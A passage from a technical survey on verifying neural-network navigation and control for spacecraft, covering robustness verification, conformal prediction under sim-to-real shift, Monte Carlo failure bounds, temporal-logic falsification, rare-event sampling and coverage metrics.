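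For a lunar landing, the AIVIONIC network detects craters instead of keypoints. The software either matches the craters to a map, which gives an absolute position, or matches them between consecutive images, which gives the motion since the last image. Hinz and colleagues required a horizontal error of at most 60 metres at 10 km altitude with the map, and at most 30 metres at 3 km without it.

The network found its maximum of 60 craters in every test image. But in random simulations, 15% of the flights with the map exceeded the horizontal limit at some point, on average for about 3% of the time. Without the map, 15% also exceeded it at some point, and 5% diverged. Good results on single images are therefore not enough to show that the navigation estimate stays within its limits.

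### No formula for a valid image

A proof needs a precisely defined set of inputs. For the comet-landing network, that set could be a range for each of its seven input numbers. A network that takes a small greyscale image of 112 by 112 pixels has 12,544 inputs, and almost every combination of pixel values looks like noise.

To exclude the noise, an engineer would need a formula that describes exactly the pictures the camera could take of the satellite. The formula would have to account for the satellite's shape and surface materials, the Sun's direction, light reflected from the Earth, and the lens and sensor. Rendering software contains an approximate version of this formula, but a proof based on it would cover only rendered images.

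Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* and conclude that valid input regions are hard to specify except in simple problems with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. Engineers therefore usually verify small regions around images they already have, which guarantees nothing about images outside those regions.

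### Worst-case bounds around one image

The usual input region allows each pixel to change independently by up to $\varepsilon$. For a network that outputs a position in the image, the property to verify is local robustness with a tolerance on each coordinate.

A more realistic region varies a few physical parameters. For instance, a change in contrast $a$ and brightness $b$ turns each pixel value $x_0$ into $a x_0 + b$. This leaves two unknowns instead of 12,544, and the verifier can treat the formula as an extra linear layer in front of the network. Changes in viewpoint are harder to describe. Rolling the camera about its viewing axis only rotates the picture, but moving around the satellite reveals surfaces that the original image does not show.

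Bukhari and colleagues tried to prove that a neural network for a small robotic car, which follows a track of LEGO road plates, is robust to independent pixel changes. The work did not involve spacecraft, but it is relevant to them because the network also turns an image into coordinates. The network has about 234,000 parameters and estimates where the centre of the track lies in a 112-by-112 image. They trained one version normally on 385 images, and another with an added penalty for violating the robustness property.

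| Tool | Outcome |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Not suitable for a network that outputs coordinates, unless modified |
| ERAN | Returned "unknown" after about five seconds |
| Reluplex and BaB | Could not process some of the network's operations |
| nnenum | Stopped with an error |
| NNV | Produced bounds, but very wide ones |

For the normally trained network and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, NNV's bounds put the track's centre between pixels 9 and 107 horizontally and between 19 and 97 vertically. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bounds covered the whole image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smaller perturbation is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image, so the bounds were too wide to be useful even for changes too small for such an image to record.

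The team takes the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but the bounds may instead be wide because the calculation is loose. The added penalty made the network much better at satisfying the property on deliberately difficult images, yet NNV's bounds for that network were slightly wider.

Some of these failures were software problems that newer tools may not have. α,β-CROWN, for example, now handles a much broader range of functions. But spacecraft networks can be far larger. The keypoint network in Neuhalfen and colleagues' validation work has about 63.5 million parameters. As with any local robustness result, even a tight bound would limit how much the output changes, not its error.

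### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds a network's error without analysing the network. To find a bound that a new error will exceed only with a chosen probability, it uses calibration images that have known answers and were not used in training.

To set a bound with a 5% error rate from 999 calibration images, an engineer runs the network on all of them and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The 950th smallest error is the bound. If it is 12 cm, the error on a new image will be at most 12 cm with a probability of at least 95%.

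The reason is a simple argument about ranks. Together with the new image, there are 1,000 errors. If the new image is exchangeable with the others, meaning that shuffling all 1,000 would not change their joint probability distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being no larger than the bound. In general, for $n$ calibration images and an error rate $\alpha$, the bound is the error with rank

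$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Nothing in the argument depends on the network's size or on the shape of the error distribution.

Small error rates require many labelled images. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999, and with exactly 999, the bound is the largest error measured on them. A rate of one in a million would require almost a million images.

The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) gives the distribution of true coverage across those sets. With 999 calibration images, true coverage usually lies between about 93.6% and 96.4%, and a team cannot tell where in that range its own set falls.

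### From keypoints to a set of poses

A pose error has six components, so Yang and Pavone apply the method to keypoints and then use geometry to find the pose. For each image, they compute the score

$$s = \max_k \; p_k\,\|y_k - q_k\|,$$

where $q_k$ is the most likely pixel in the heatmap for keypoint $k$, $p_k$ is its probability, and $y_k$ is the true location. The score is large when the network is confident and wrong. Calibration gives a threshold $\tau$ for the score, and each keypoint in a new image gets a disk of radius $\tau/p_k$ around $q_k$. If $\tau$ is 2 pixels, a keypoint with a peak probability of 0.5 gets a radius of 4 pixels, and one with 0.1 gets a radius of 20.

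Because the score uses the worst keypoint, all the true keypoints lie in their disks at once with the chosen probability. Separate 95% disks for 11 keypoints would guarantee only a 45% probability that all 11 lie in their disks.

The pose set contains every pose that would place all the keypoints inside their disks. The true pose is in this set exactly when the true keypoints are in their disks, so the two events have the same probability. When no pose fits all the disks, the set is empty, which is a sign that the estimate is unreliable.

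A mission requirement needs an error limit, so Yang and Pavone search the set for the pose farthest from their estimate. This search took about eight seconds per image on a workstation, and a looser version took about 0.1 seconds. For comparison, the AIVIONIC rendezvous system had to produce a navigation estimate within 0.8 seconds. When the disks are large, the limit on attitude error can reach 180 degrees, which allows any orientation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (2025) uses conformal keypoint bounds to calculate ellipsoids that enclose the pose uncertainty.

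### Synthetic calibration and laboratory tests

Labelled calibration images of a satellite are usually synthetic, so they are not exchangeable with images from orbit. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) measured how this affects the guarantee. They used SPEED+, a public dataset of the Tango satellite, and trained a keypoint network on its rendered images only. The test images were laboratory photographs of a mock-up, 6,740 under diffuse light like that reflected from the Earth (Lightbox) and 2,791 under a direct lamp that imitates the Sun (Sunlamp).

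As a remedy, the team also tried using CycleGAN, an image-translation network, to make the synthetic calibration images look like the laboratory ones. Translation changes the texture and lighting but should leave the satellite in the same place, so the original labels remain valid. The table shows the results for a target coverage of 90%.

| Calibration images | Test images | True pose in the set | Set empty | Set not empty, true pose outside it |
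|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Lightbox | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Synthetic | Sunlamp | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Translated | Lightbox | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Translated | Sunlamp | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

The last column is the most dangerous, because the spacecraft would have no sign that anything was wrong. With a 70% target, synthetic calibration covered only 10.4% of the Lightbox images and 1.5% of the Sunlamp images, but with a 95% target it covered more than 96% of both. A team that tested only the 95% setting would have found no problem, even though the guarantee no longer had a basis.

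Translation restored the coverage but reduced precision. In the example images, typical disk radii grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. In the earlier example of two keypoints 100 pixels apart, an 11-pixel radius would limit the distance to between 8.2 and 12.8 metres, while an 86-pixel radius would set no upper limit. The 11 keypoints on Tango constrain the pose much better than two would, but the median position error on Lightbox still rose from 2.6 cm to almost 12 cm, because the estimate is an average of poses sampled from the disks.

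Translated images do not restore the formal guarantee either. If $P$ is the distribution of scores on the translated images and $Q$ the distribution on real ones, then

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - d_{TV}(P, Q),$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. Measuring it would require labelled real images, which are what the team lacks in the first place. The test was also favourable, because the translation network had trained on the laboratory test images, though without their labels. A spacecraft's designers will not have the flight images in advance.

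### Successive frames and difficult lighting

Consecutive frames from a camera are nearly identical, so their errors are too. Yang and Pavone warn that the exchangeability assumption typically fails when all the calibration images come from one video. A set of 999 frames from a single approach may contain little more information than a few dozen well-separated views. For their own tests, Yang and Pavone chose a dataset whose creators had divided the possible viewing directions into equal parts and taken at most one image from each. With 200 calibration images, coverage was generally within five percentage points of the 90% target.

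Even with good calibration images, a 95% guarantee for each frame is a weak guarantee for a whole approach. If the errors in 100 frames were independent, the chance that all of them stayed within their bounds would be 0.6%. If the errors are correlated, those outside the bounds may come in a long run, which is harder for a filter to smooth out. One solution is to treat each approach as a single sample and use its largest error as the score. The guarantee then covers the whole approach, but calibration requires 999 separate approaches instead of 999 images.

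The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. Suppose 90% of images have ordinary lighting and the bound holds for 99% of them, while the other 10% have strong glare and the bound holds for only 59%. Overall coverage is still 95%. If the Sun's position causes glare throughout the final metres of an approach, coverage there is 59%. Calibrating separately for each lighting condition would fix this, provided the team can list the conditions and collect enough images of each.

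### Filter consistency

A navigation filter's covariance states how large its errors should be, and other software relies on it. In the system that Ahmed and colleagues tested, for example, a safety module uses the filter's estimates to predict collisions. A filter is consistent if its actual errors match its covariance. The standard check is

$$\eta = e^{\top} P^{-1} e,$$

where $e$ is the difference between the estimated and true states and $P$ is now the covariance. For a consistent filter, the average of $\eta$ equals the number of state variables. With three position coordinates, an average of 3 is right, while an average of 12 means that the errors are typically twice as large as the covariance indicates. A very low average means that the filter is too cautious.

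Correlated image errors easily make a filter overconfident. Suppose every distance measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 cm, plus a constant 10 cm bias from the lighting. If the filter treats the errors as independent and the distance stays constant, the standard deviation it calculates falls to 2 cm after 100 images. But the bias does not average out, so the real error is still around 10 cm and the average of $\eta$ is about 26 instead of 1.

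Consistency does not bound the worst-case error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 99.7% of them lie within three standard deviations in each coordinate. For an arbitrary distribution, the covariance guarantees only that 89% of them do.

Ahmed and colleagues compared true errors with filter covariances in a simulated approach to the satellite Tango at separations of roughly 7 to 10 metres. They ran the approach once with rendered images and once with images from a robotic twin, in which two robot arms at Stanford moved a real camera and a half-scale model of the satellite. The average errors were 4.6 cm in position and 3.2 degrees in attitude with rendered images, and 12.5 cm and 4.1 degrees with laboratory images.

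For most of the approach, the filter's covariance was nearly the same in both runs, but the position error was almost three times as large in the laboratory run. If the errors were spread over the three axes in the same way, $\eta$ would be roughly ten times larger in that run. A filter tuned on rendered images can therefore produce much the same covariance when its measurements get worse. The filter was not necessarily overconfident in the laboratory run, because its covariance may have been too large for the rendered images.

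The filter's covariance did jump briefly once, a little over two hours into the run, when the heatmaps became faint, spread out or split between two locations. The researchers traced the poor heatmaps to low contrast and to a piece of laboratory background that their software had failed to mask. The laboratory run also used 20% more manoeuvring effort, partly because larger estimation errors triggered a backup controller.

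### Synthetic, laboratory and flight images

Laboratory images are harder for these networks than rendered ones, but this does not make them equivalent to flight images. Some of the difficulty comes from the laboratory itself, as the unmasked background shows. In *Validation Methodologies for AI-Based Vision Systems for Autonomous Navigation in Space*, Rebsamen, Höfflin and Wassner (2026) distinguish technical differences between images from differences that reduce pose accuracy, and consider it an open question whether the two are the same. They filmed synthetic scenes on a display with a real camera and found that changes too small for a person to see could affect the pose estimate.

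In closed-loop tests, the images also have to respond to the spacecraft's motion. Rendering accurate images is often too slow for this, and robotic laboratories are expensive to set up. Neuhalfen and colleagues propose view synthesis, which takes the most similar image in an existing dataset and warps it to the new camera pose in real time.

Tests of the method on three datasets compared 10,000 synthesised images per dataset with the originals. The requirement was that a network's keypoint errors stay within 1% of the distance to the satellite in 99.7% of cases. The difference between two viewpoints is scored from 0 to 1, where 0 means warping can reproduce the new view almost perfectly.

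| Dataset | Largest difference that meets the requirement | Largest gap in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SPEED+ (rendered) | 0.024 | 0.0045 |
| ESA-Airbus (laboratory) | 0.087 | 0.31 |
| SwissCube (rendered) | 0.001 | 0.0071 |

Only SPEED+ has images close enough together for view synthesis to work from any viewpoint. The method also cannot change the lighting. It makes closed-loop tests faster, but because it only warps synthetic images, it does not reduce the gap between synthetic and flight images.

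None of these studies measures that gap directly. The "real" images in Chenni and colleagues' paper come from a laboratory, and Ahmed and colleagues leave the comparison with space data to future work.

The same caution applies to ESA's most recent accuracy figures. Casasco reports that a satellite pose network completed in 2025 achieves a "sub-metric" position error, an attitude error below 1.5 degrees and more than 99% valid solutions "in standard scenarios". It processes up to 69 images per second on small embedded computers. The network was trained on synthetic images, and Casasco does not say which images were used to test it or how far away the satellite was.

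An error just under one metre would be almost four times the 25 cm that AIVIONIC required for capture. At one image per second, a 1% failure rate would mean about six invalid solutions in a ten-minute approach. The filter could probably ignore six isolated failures, but six in a row during the last few metres could end the approach.

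## Statistical bounds and temporal-logic robustness from simulation

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to give a statistical guarantee for one component. A simulation campaign gives a similar guarantee for a whole flight. An engineer runs the complete loop many times under random conditions and counts the failures to bound the failure probability. The temporal-logic robustness degree measures how close each run came to failing. Both measures work for a network of any size because they only need its behaviour in the simulator.

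### How many runs without a failure

Suppose each simulated flight fails with an unknown probability $p$. Then $N$ independent flights all succeed with probability $(1-p)^N$. To claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below a limit $p_{\max}$, the engineer needs so many successful runs that a vehicle exactly at the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

$$(1-p_{\max})^N \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_{\max})}.$$

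A common requirement is 99.73% success, the three-standard-deviation level of a normal distribution. With $p_{\max} = 0.0027$, the formula gives 1,108.03, so the engineer needs 1,109 runs without a failure. The ECSS control-performance handbook (2010) gives 1,108 because its method initially treats all values of $p$ as equally likely, which has the same effect as one extra successful run.

When $p_{\max}$ is small, $N$ is close to $3/p_{\max}$, so showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million runs. At ten seconds per run on one processor, 1,109 runs take about three hours and three million take almost a year.

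The test also rejects many good vehicles. A vehicle that fails in 0.1% of flights easily meets the 99.73% requirement, but it has a 67% chance of failing at least once in 1,109 runs. *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, by Hanson and Beard, calls the chance of accepting a bad design consumer risk and the chance of rejecting a good one producer risk. NASA typically limits consumer risk to 10%, which requires 852 runs if none fail, 1,440 if one fails, or 2,473 if three fail.

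More runs reduce the producer risk. For a vehicle with a true failure rate of 0.20% and a limit of 0.27%, a test of 2,000 runs that allows two failures rejects the design about 75% of the time. A test of 20,000 runs that allows 44 failures rejects it about 25% of the time.

The same calculation can bound a measured quantity. With 95% confidence, at least 99.73% of all flights will have a touchdown speed no higher than the highest in 1,109 runs, whatever the distribution of touchdown speeds.

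### The sampled conditions and the simulator

The bound applies only to flights drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones. If the starting state of the one-state loop is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, it lies outside the region of attraction, $|x| < 2$, in only 0.006% of cases. A campaign of 1,109 runs would then have a 93% chance of no failures. If the standard deviation in flight is 0.8, the loop fails in 1.2% of cases, more than four times the bound that a failure-free campaign would give.

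Wind had a similar effect in SENER's study of a spacecraft landing under a parafoil (a steerable parachute). Hewing, Gramlich and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Guidance, Navigation, and Control of Autonomous Parafoils*, required the vehicle to land within 150 metres of its target. With conventional guidance and no error in the assumed wind, 90% of simulated landings were within 28 metres. With the largest wind error they tested, the 90% distance rose to 186 metres, so more than a tenth of landings were outside the limit. The median distance rose only from 16 to 27 metres, so a team that checked only the median would have noticed little change.

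Some uncertain parameters, such as a launcher's lift coefficient, have one true value that does not vary from flight to flight. If engineers draw such a parameter at random for each simulation run and 0.2% of the runs fail, every flight could have a 1-in-500 chance of failing, or there could be a 1-in-500 chance that the vehicle fails on every flight. Hanson and Beard recommend running separate campaigns for a heavy, slow version of the launcher and a light, fast one. In a single mixed campaign, the overall success rate can look acceptable even when the slow version does much worse.

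*Relative Entropy-Bounded Ambiguous Chance Constraints* (2026) takes a more general approach, calculating an upper bound on risk that allows the true distribution to differ from the assumed one up to a limit on relative entropy. In its simulated encounter between two spacecraft, the usual linearised prediction underestimated the collision risk near the end of the trajectory because nonlinear errors had built up.

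More simulation runs cannot reveal an effect that the simulator leaves out. This is especially concerning with reinforcement learning, because the network may have trained in the same simulator and learned to exploit its errors.

### Retuning on the same runs

Suppose a campaign of 1,109 runs produces three failures, and the team adjusts the controller until those three runs succeed. Repeating the same runs now produces no failures, but the adjustment may have fixed only those three cases. The formula no longer applies because the team used the test runs to choose the controller. Retraining a network on its failed runs has the same problem.

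The team can use those runs for development and keep a fresh set of random conditions for the final test. But if it draws a fresh set after every failure and stops at the first success, a bad design gets many chances to pass. A design exactly at the 0.27% limit passes one test 5% of the time, and at least one of 20 independent tests 64% of the time. To keep the overall chance of wrongly passing to at most 5% across 20 planned attempts, the team can allow each attempt only a 0.25% chance, which raises the runs needed per test to 2,217.

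### The temporal-logic robustness degree

Counting failures treats a landing at 2.99 m/s the same as one at 1 m/s if the limit is 3 m/s. The temporal-logic robustness degree is a signed number that measures how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a timed requirement. Engineers calculate it from a requirement written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change with time.

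The simplest statement has the form $f(x(t)) \ge 0$, such as $3 - v \ge 0$ for a speed limit. Engineers combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not", and with two timed operators. $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now, and $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ means that it holds at some moment in that interval. The degree $\rho$ follows from these rules:

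$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(f \ge 0,\, t) &= f(x(t)), & \rho(\text{not } \varphi,\, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t), \\
\rho(\varphi \text{ and } \psi,\, t) &= \min\{\rho(\varphi,t),\, \rho(\psi,t)\}, & \rho(\varphi \text{ or } \psi,\, t) &= \max\{\rho(\varphi,t),\, \rho(\psi,t)\}, \\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\, t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t'), & \rho(F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t').
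\end{aligned}$$

A positive degree means that the trajectory meets the requirement, and a negative one means that it does not.

For the one-state loop, the requirement "get within 0.5 of zero in the first three seconds" becomes $F_{[0,3]}(0.5 - |x| \ge 0)$. A trajectory starting at 1.5 falls to 0.1 in that time, so its robustness degree is 0.4. A trajectory starting at 1.95 eventually returns to zero but is still at 1.0 after three seconds, so its degree is $-0.5$. A trajectory starting at 2.1 only moves away from zero, so it is closest at the start and its degree is $-1.6$.

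A landing requirement usually combines quantities with different units. With limits of 3 m/s and 150 metres, suppose a vehicle lands at 2.4 m/s, 90 metres from its target. Dividing each margin by its limit gives

$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{3 - 2.4}{3},\ \frac{150 - 90}{150}\right\} = \min\{0.2,\ 0.4\} = 0.2.$$

Changing the scaling changes the degree and can change which of two landings looks worse. The table adds a second landing, at 1.8 m/s and 135 metres.

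| Scaling | 2.4 m/s, 90 m | 1.8 m/s, 135 m | Worse landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of each limit | min(0.2, 0.4) = 0.2 | min(0.4, 0.1) = 0.1 | Second |
| Plain m/s and metres | min(0.6, 60) = 0.6 | min(1.2, 15) = 1.2 | First |
| Standard deviations (0.2 m/s and 40 m) | min(3, 1.5) = 1.5 | min(6, 0.4) = 0.4 | Second |

Positive scaling factors never change the sign of the degree, so both landings pass in every row. But a requirement such as "the degree shall be at least 0.2" has no definite meaning unless it also specifies the scaling. Plain units are the worst choice here, because a position margin of 60 metres will almost never be the smaller number, and position then has no effect on the degree until the vehicle has nearly missed its target.

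### Searching for the worst case

ESA's *Enhanced probabilistic tools to improve verification and validation of space control systems* (2021) warns that Monte Carlo campaigns may miss combinations of conditions that are rare but critical. Falsification searches for these combinations by treating the robustness degree as a function of the uncertain conditions, such as wind and starting position, and using an optimiser to minimise it. If the degree drops below zero, the optimiser has found a counterexample.

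Bayesian optimisation is useful for this when each simulation is slow:

1. It simulates a few scattered conditions and calculates the degree for each.
2. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the degree for untested conditions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. It simulates the condition where the model predicts a low degree or is very unsure.
4. It updates the model and repeats until the simulation budget runs out.

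This works well if the degree falls gradually towards the failures, but it can miss a small region of failures surrounded by good flights. With six uncertain parameters, a region that covers a fifth of each parameter's range fills only 0.0064% of the space, so 200 random runs would have about a 1.3% chance of hitting it. An optimiser does no better if the degree does not fall as the search approaches the region. The sample-size formula cannot give a failure probability from a search that finds no failures, because the optimiser did not draw its conditions from the distribution expected in flight.

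For a linear controller, engineers can calculate a guaranteed worst case instead. Martin, Winkler and Belien (2023), in *Towards New V&V in AOCS/GNC for Industrial Efficiency*, did this for the weather satellite MetOp-SG, which has 20 uncertain quantities. For each measure, they identified the quantities that mattered most (at most six), calculated the worst case over those, and used it as the starting point for a local search over all 20. The gain margin about one axis was 15.1 dB without uncertainty, 13.2 dB after the first calculation and 13.0 dB after the local search. The final 0.2 dB drop shows that the first calculation missed part of the worst case by leaving out the less important quantities.

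Guaranteed bounds can be too pessimistic, and random simulation can be too optimistic. The thesis *Cross Entropy-based Analysis of Spacecraft Control Systems* calls this a critical gap in how industry checks spacecraft controllers.

### SENER's parafoil search

SENER's benchmark was based on Space Rider, a reusable ESA spacecraft. Besides meeting the 150-metre limit, the vehicle had to touch down with a vertical speed below 3 m/s and without sideways loads. To make the problem harder, the team set the landing in Yosemite Valley, where the simulated wind varied in all three dimensions. The same search would work on a neural network.

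Hewing and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to search for the worst outcome within a given range of conditions. They also used it to search for a robustness radius, which is how far the spacecraft could be from its planned position at the start of the final guidance phase and still land acceptably. The second search covered roughly two kilometres in each direction and used 200 simulations. Landing performance depended strongly on the direction of the position error, and the worst direction determined the radius.

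This radius is only an estimate, unlike the proven local robustness radius of a network. If 200 points were spread evenly over a square four kilometres wide, they would be about 280 metres apart. The optimiser places more of them where it predicts failure is more likely, but no calculation establishes what happens between them.

Noise was a major difficulty. Because the wind is random, the same setting gives a different landing each time, and one unlucky gust can make a good setting look bad. The team studied this in several million simulations of two simple systems, a mass on a spring and an inverted pendulum. On the full parafoil, the optimiser became less reliable as the noise and the number of parameters grew. Tuning six guidance parameters at once gave satisfactory results, but they were probably only local optima. A worst-case search that stops at a local optimum understates the worst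 case.

The team could express all its requirements in temporal logic, but often found this "over the top" because most were simple enough to write directly as margins. Temporal logic is more useful for requirements about order and timing, such as "slow down before turning, and stay slow for ten seconds".

### The learned rocket landing

Deimos ran a more conventional simulation campaign for its reinforcement-learning controller for the RETALT-1 rocket stage. The proofs for this vehicle covered only a vertical descent, so random simulation is the main evidence for the full landing. Rosa and colleagues varied the propellant mass, the starting position and velocity, and the wind. They required the stage to land within 10 metres of the target, at no more than 3 m/s horizontally and 10 m/s vertically, with an incidence angle of at most 5 degrees and a rotation rate of at most 3 degrees per second.

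Of the 1,000 runs, 30 failed, all by exceeding only the horizontal speed limit, by less than 1.5 m/s. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate is below about 4%. That bound is far above the 0.27% that a 99.73% requirement allows. The simulations also assumed perfect navigation.

The network also succeeded in all 50 runs without wind. These runs are too few to establish that wind caused the failures, because a controller with a 3% failure rate would pass all 50 about 22% of the time. Fifty successes show only that the failure rate without wind is below 5.8%, with 95% confidence.

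The robustness degree of one published landing shows a different weakness. The stage touched down 2.1 metres from the target at 1.2 m/s horizontally and 2.7 m/s vertically, tilted by 4.2 degrees and rotating at 2.5 degrees per second. If the incidence angle is the tilt, and each margin is a fraction of its limit, the robustness degree is 0.16, which is the margin for tilt. The margin is 0.17 for rotation and 0.60 for horizontal speed. A single landing is therefore a poor guide to which requirement will fail first across a campaign.

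The conventional baseline was successive convexification, which recalculated an optimal trajectory every five seconds in flight.

| Average over the campaign | Neural network | Conventional baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel used | 10,304 kg | 9,763 kg |
| Position error | 4.0 m | 8.8 m |
| Velocity error | 2.9 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

Rosa and colleagues conclude that the network landed more accurately than the baseline but used more fuel. The network was more accurate in position, but its velocity error was about twice the baseline's. They do not give a success rate for the baseline, and the velocity errors do not help to estimate one. In the published landing, most of the network's speed was vertical, where the limit is much looser, so the averages do not show which controller would break the horizontal limit more often.

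In its final review, Deimos said the network had passed all its tests "with high level of confidence", but listed robustness to wind and to starting conditions among the points to improve. Deimos's design tool includes S-TaLiRo, a falsification program. A natural next step would be to use it to search for the starting states and gusts that produce the highest horizontal speed.

### Estimating the probability of rare failures

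When three million runs are too many, Hanson and Beard suggest fitting a distribution to the results of a smaller campaign and extrapolating to the one-in-a-million level. They warn that the estimate will be very uncertain. Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by making failures more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. If flight conditions $x$ have probability density $p(x)$, the engineer draws them from another density $q(x)$ and estimates the failure probability as

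$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio $p/q$ reduces the weight of failures that the new density $q$ makes more likely. As *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) explains, the estimate is correct on average, and the hard part is choosing a $q$ that keeps its variance low.

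In the one-state loop with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one start in 16,000 fails. If an engineer instead draws half the starts around $2$ and half around $-2$, with the same standard deviation, about half of them fail. Then 1,000 runs are enough to estimate the failure probability with a relative standard error of about 7%. Ordinary sampling would need about 3.5 million runs to be as accurate.

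Drawing all the starts around $+2$ would almost never produce a failure on the negative side. The estimate would be about half the true value, but its calculated error would still look small. The same problem occurs with real vehicles that can fail in several unrelated ways. The cross-entropy method chooses $q$ automatically by moving it towards failures in stages, but *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that it becomes less stable when the failures form separate groups. A newer method in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) gave accurate estimates on its test problems for probabilities down to one in 100,000, which is ten times more frequent than one in a million.

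Subset simulation estimates a small failure probability in steps. An engineer could first estimate how often the robustness degree falls below 0.5, then how often it falls below 0.3 in those flights, and so on down to zero. The failure probability is the product of the probabilities from each step, so six steps at one in ten each give one in a million. Each step needs far fewer runs than a direct estimate.

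Importance sampling could help with simulations of rare faults. *Integrated Lander-Propulsion-GNC Framework for Autonomous Lunar Powered Descent* (2026) ran 1,000 simulated descents with ten such faults, including an engine shutoff and a computer reset. Their combined chance of occurring was about 2.5% per run. If the faults were equally likely, each would appear 2.5 times on average, and there would be a 57% chance that at least one never appeared. Triggering each fault in 5% of runs would give about 50 examples of each, and a weight of one twentieth would correct for the higher rate.

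Other space researchers already use importance sampling, though not to verify controllers. *Increasing Determinism of All-vs-all Orbital Evolution Simulators* (2025) applies it to simulations of the evolving orbits of large numbers of objects, and *A Bayesian Approach to Low-Thrust Maneuvering Spacecraft Tracking* (2024) uses it to track a spacecraft that manoeuvres unexpectedly.

### Adaptive stress testing

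An engineer who has to fix a controller may care less about the exact failure probability than about how it is most likely to fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, turns this into a reinforcement-learning problem. A second learning program chooses the disturbances at each moment of the flight, such as gusts and sensor errors, and tries to make the vehicle fail using the most probable sequence it can find:

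$$\text{maximise } \sum_t \log p(d_t) \quad \text{subject to the flight ending in failure},$$

where $d_t$ is the disturbance at time $t$. Without the probability term, the program could simply choose a hurricane. With it, a failure caused by a few moderate gusts scores better than one caused by a single gust that almost never happens.

The method treats the vehicle as a black box. One version only needs to control the simulator's random-number generator, so engineers can use it on large existing simulators. Lee tested it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system and looked for the most likely ways two aircraft could come dangerously close. A second version looks for conditions in which one system fails and another does not. For the rocket landing, this could find gusts that make the neural network fail but not the conventional baseline, cases that the campaign averages cannot reveal.

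## Coverage measures and what the space standards ask for

Thousands of successful simulations may still leave parts of the software or some mission conditions untested. To measure coverage, engineers list what the tests should exercise and calculate the percentage that they have exercised. Engineers already use such measures, with firm thresholds, for conventional flight code. Researchers have proposed equivalents for neural networks, but a high score is a poor predictor of whether the tests will find faults, and European space guidance does not set a required score.

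### Statement, branch and MC/DC coverage

Suppose a lander's software contains this rule:

`if altitude < 50 and speed > 3: abort`

Statement coverage is the share of program statements that the tests run. One test at 40 metres and 4 m/s runs both the check and the abort. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the lander does not abort. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Adding tests at 60 metres and 4 m/s, and at 40 metres and 2 m/s, meets this requirement, because each changes one condition from the first test and prevents the abort. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", both added tests would expose the mistake.

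These measures are useful for conventional code because the code itself contains the decisions that engineers want to check. A neural network runs the same few lines for every input, and its behaviour depends on its weights, which are data. In the one-state loop, a programmer might write ReLU as "if the sum is negative, return zero, otherwise return the sum". At $x = 0$, the sums in the two neurons are $1$ and $-1$, so a single run takes both branches. The check has only one condition, so this run also completes MC/DC. A single test at $x = 0$, where the correct command is zero, therefore achieves 100% coverage on all three measures without testing the command at any other input.

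### Neuron coverage and its variants

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. It compared neuron coverage with line coverage on ten random inputs and concluded that neuron coverage was a much better measure of how thorough the tests were. On three networks that read handwritten digits, even the full set of 10,000 test images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

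*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) defines the main variants. The table applies them to the one-state loop, assuming training states from $-1.9$ to $1.9$ and two test flights, one starting at each end of that range.

| Measure | What the tests must achieve for each neuron | Score of the two flights |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | An output above a threshold, here zero | 2 of 2 |
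| k-multisection coverage | An output in each of $k$ equal sections of its training range | All sections, with frequent enough sampling |
| Boundary coverage | One output above its training range and one below | 0 of 4 |
| Strong activation coverage | An output above its training range | 0 of 2 |
| Top-k coverage, $k = 1$ | The highest output in its layer | 1 of 2, ignoring ties at zero |

Both neurons are off at $-1.9$ and on at $1.9$. Flights from these two starting points converge to zero and enter the region where only one neuron is on, so together they produce every on-off pattern this network can have. A flight from $2.1$ diverges, although both neurons are also on there.

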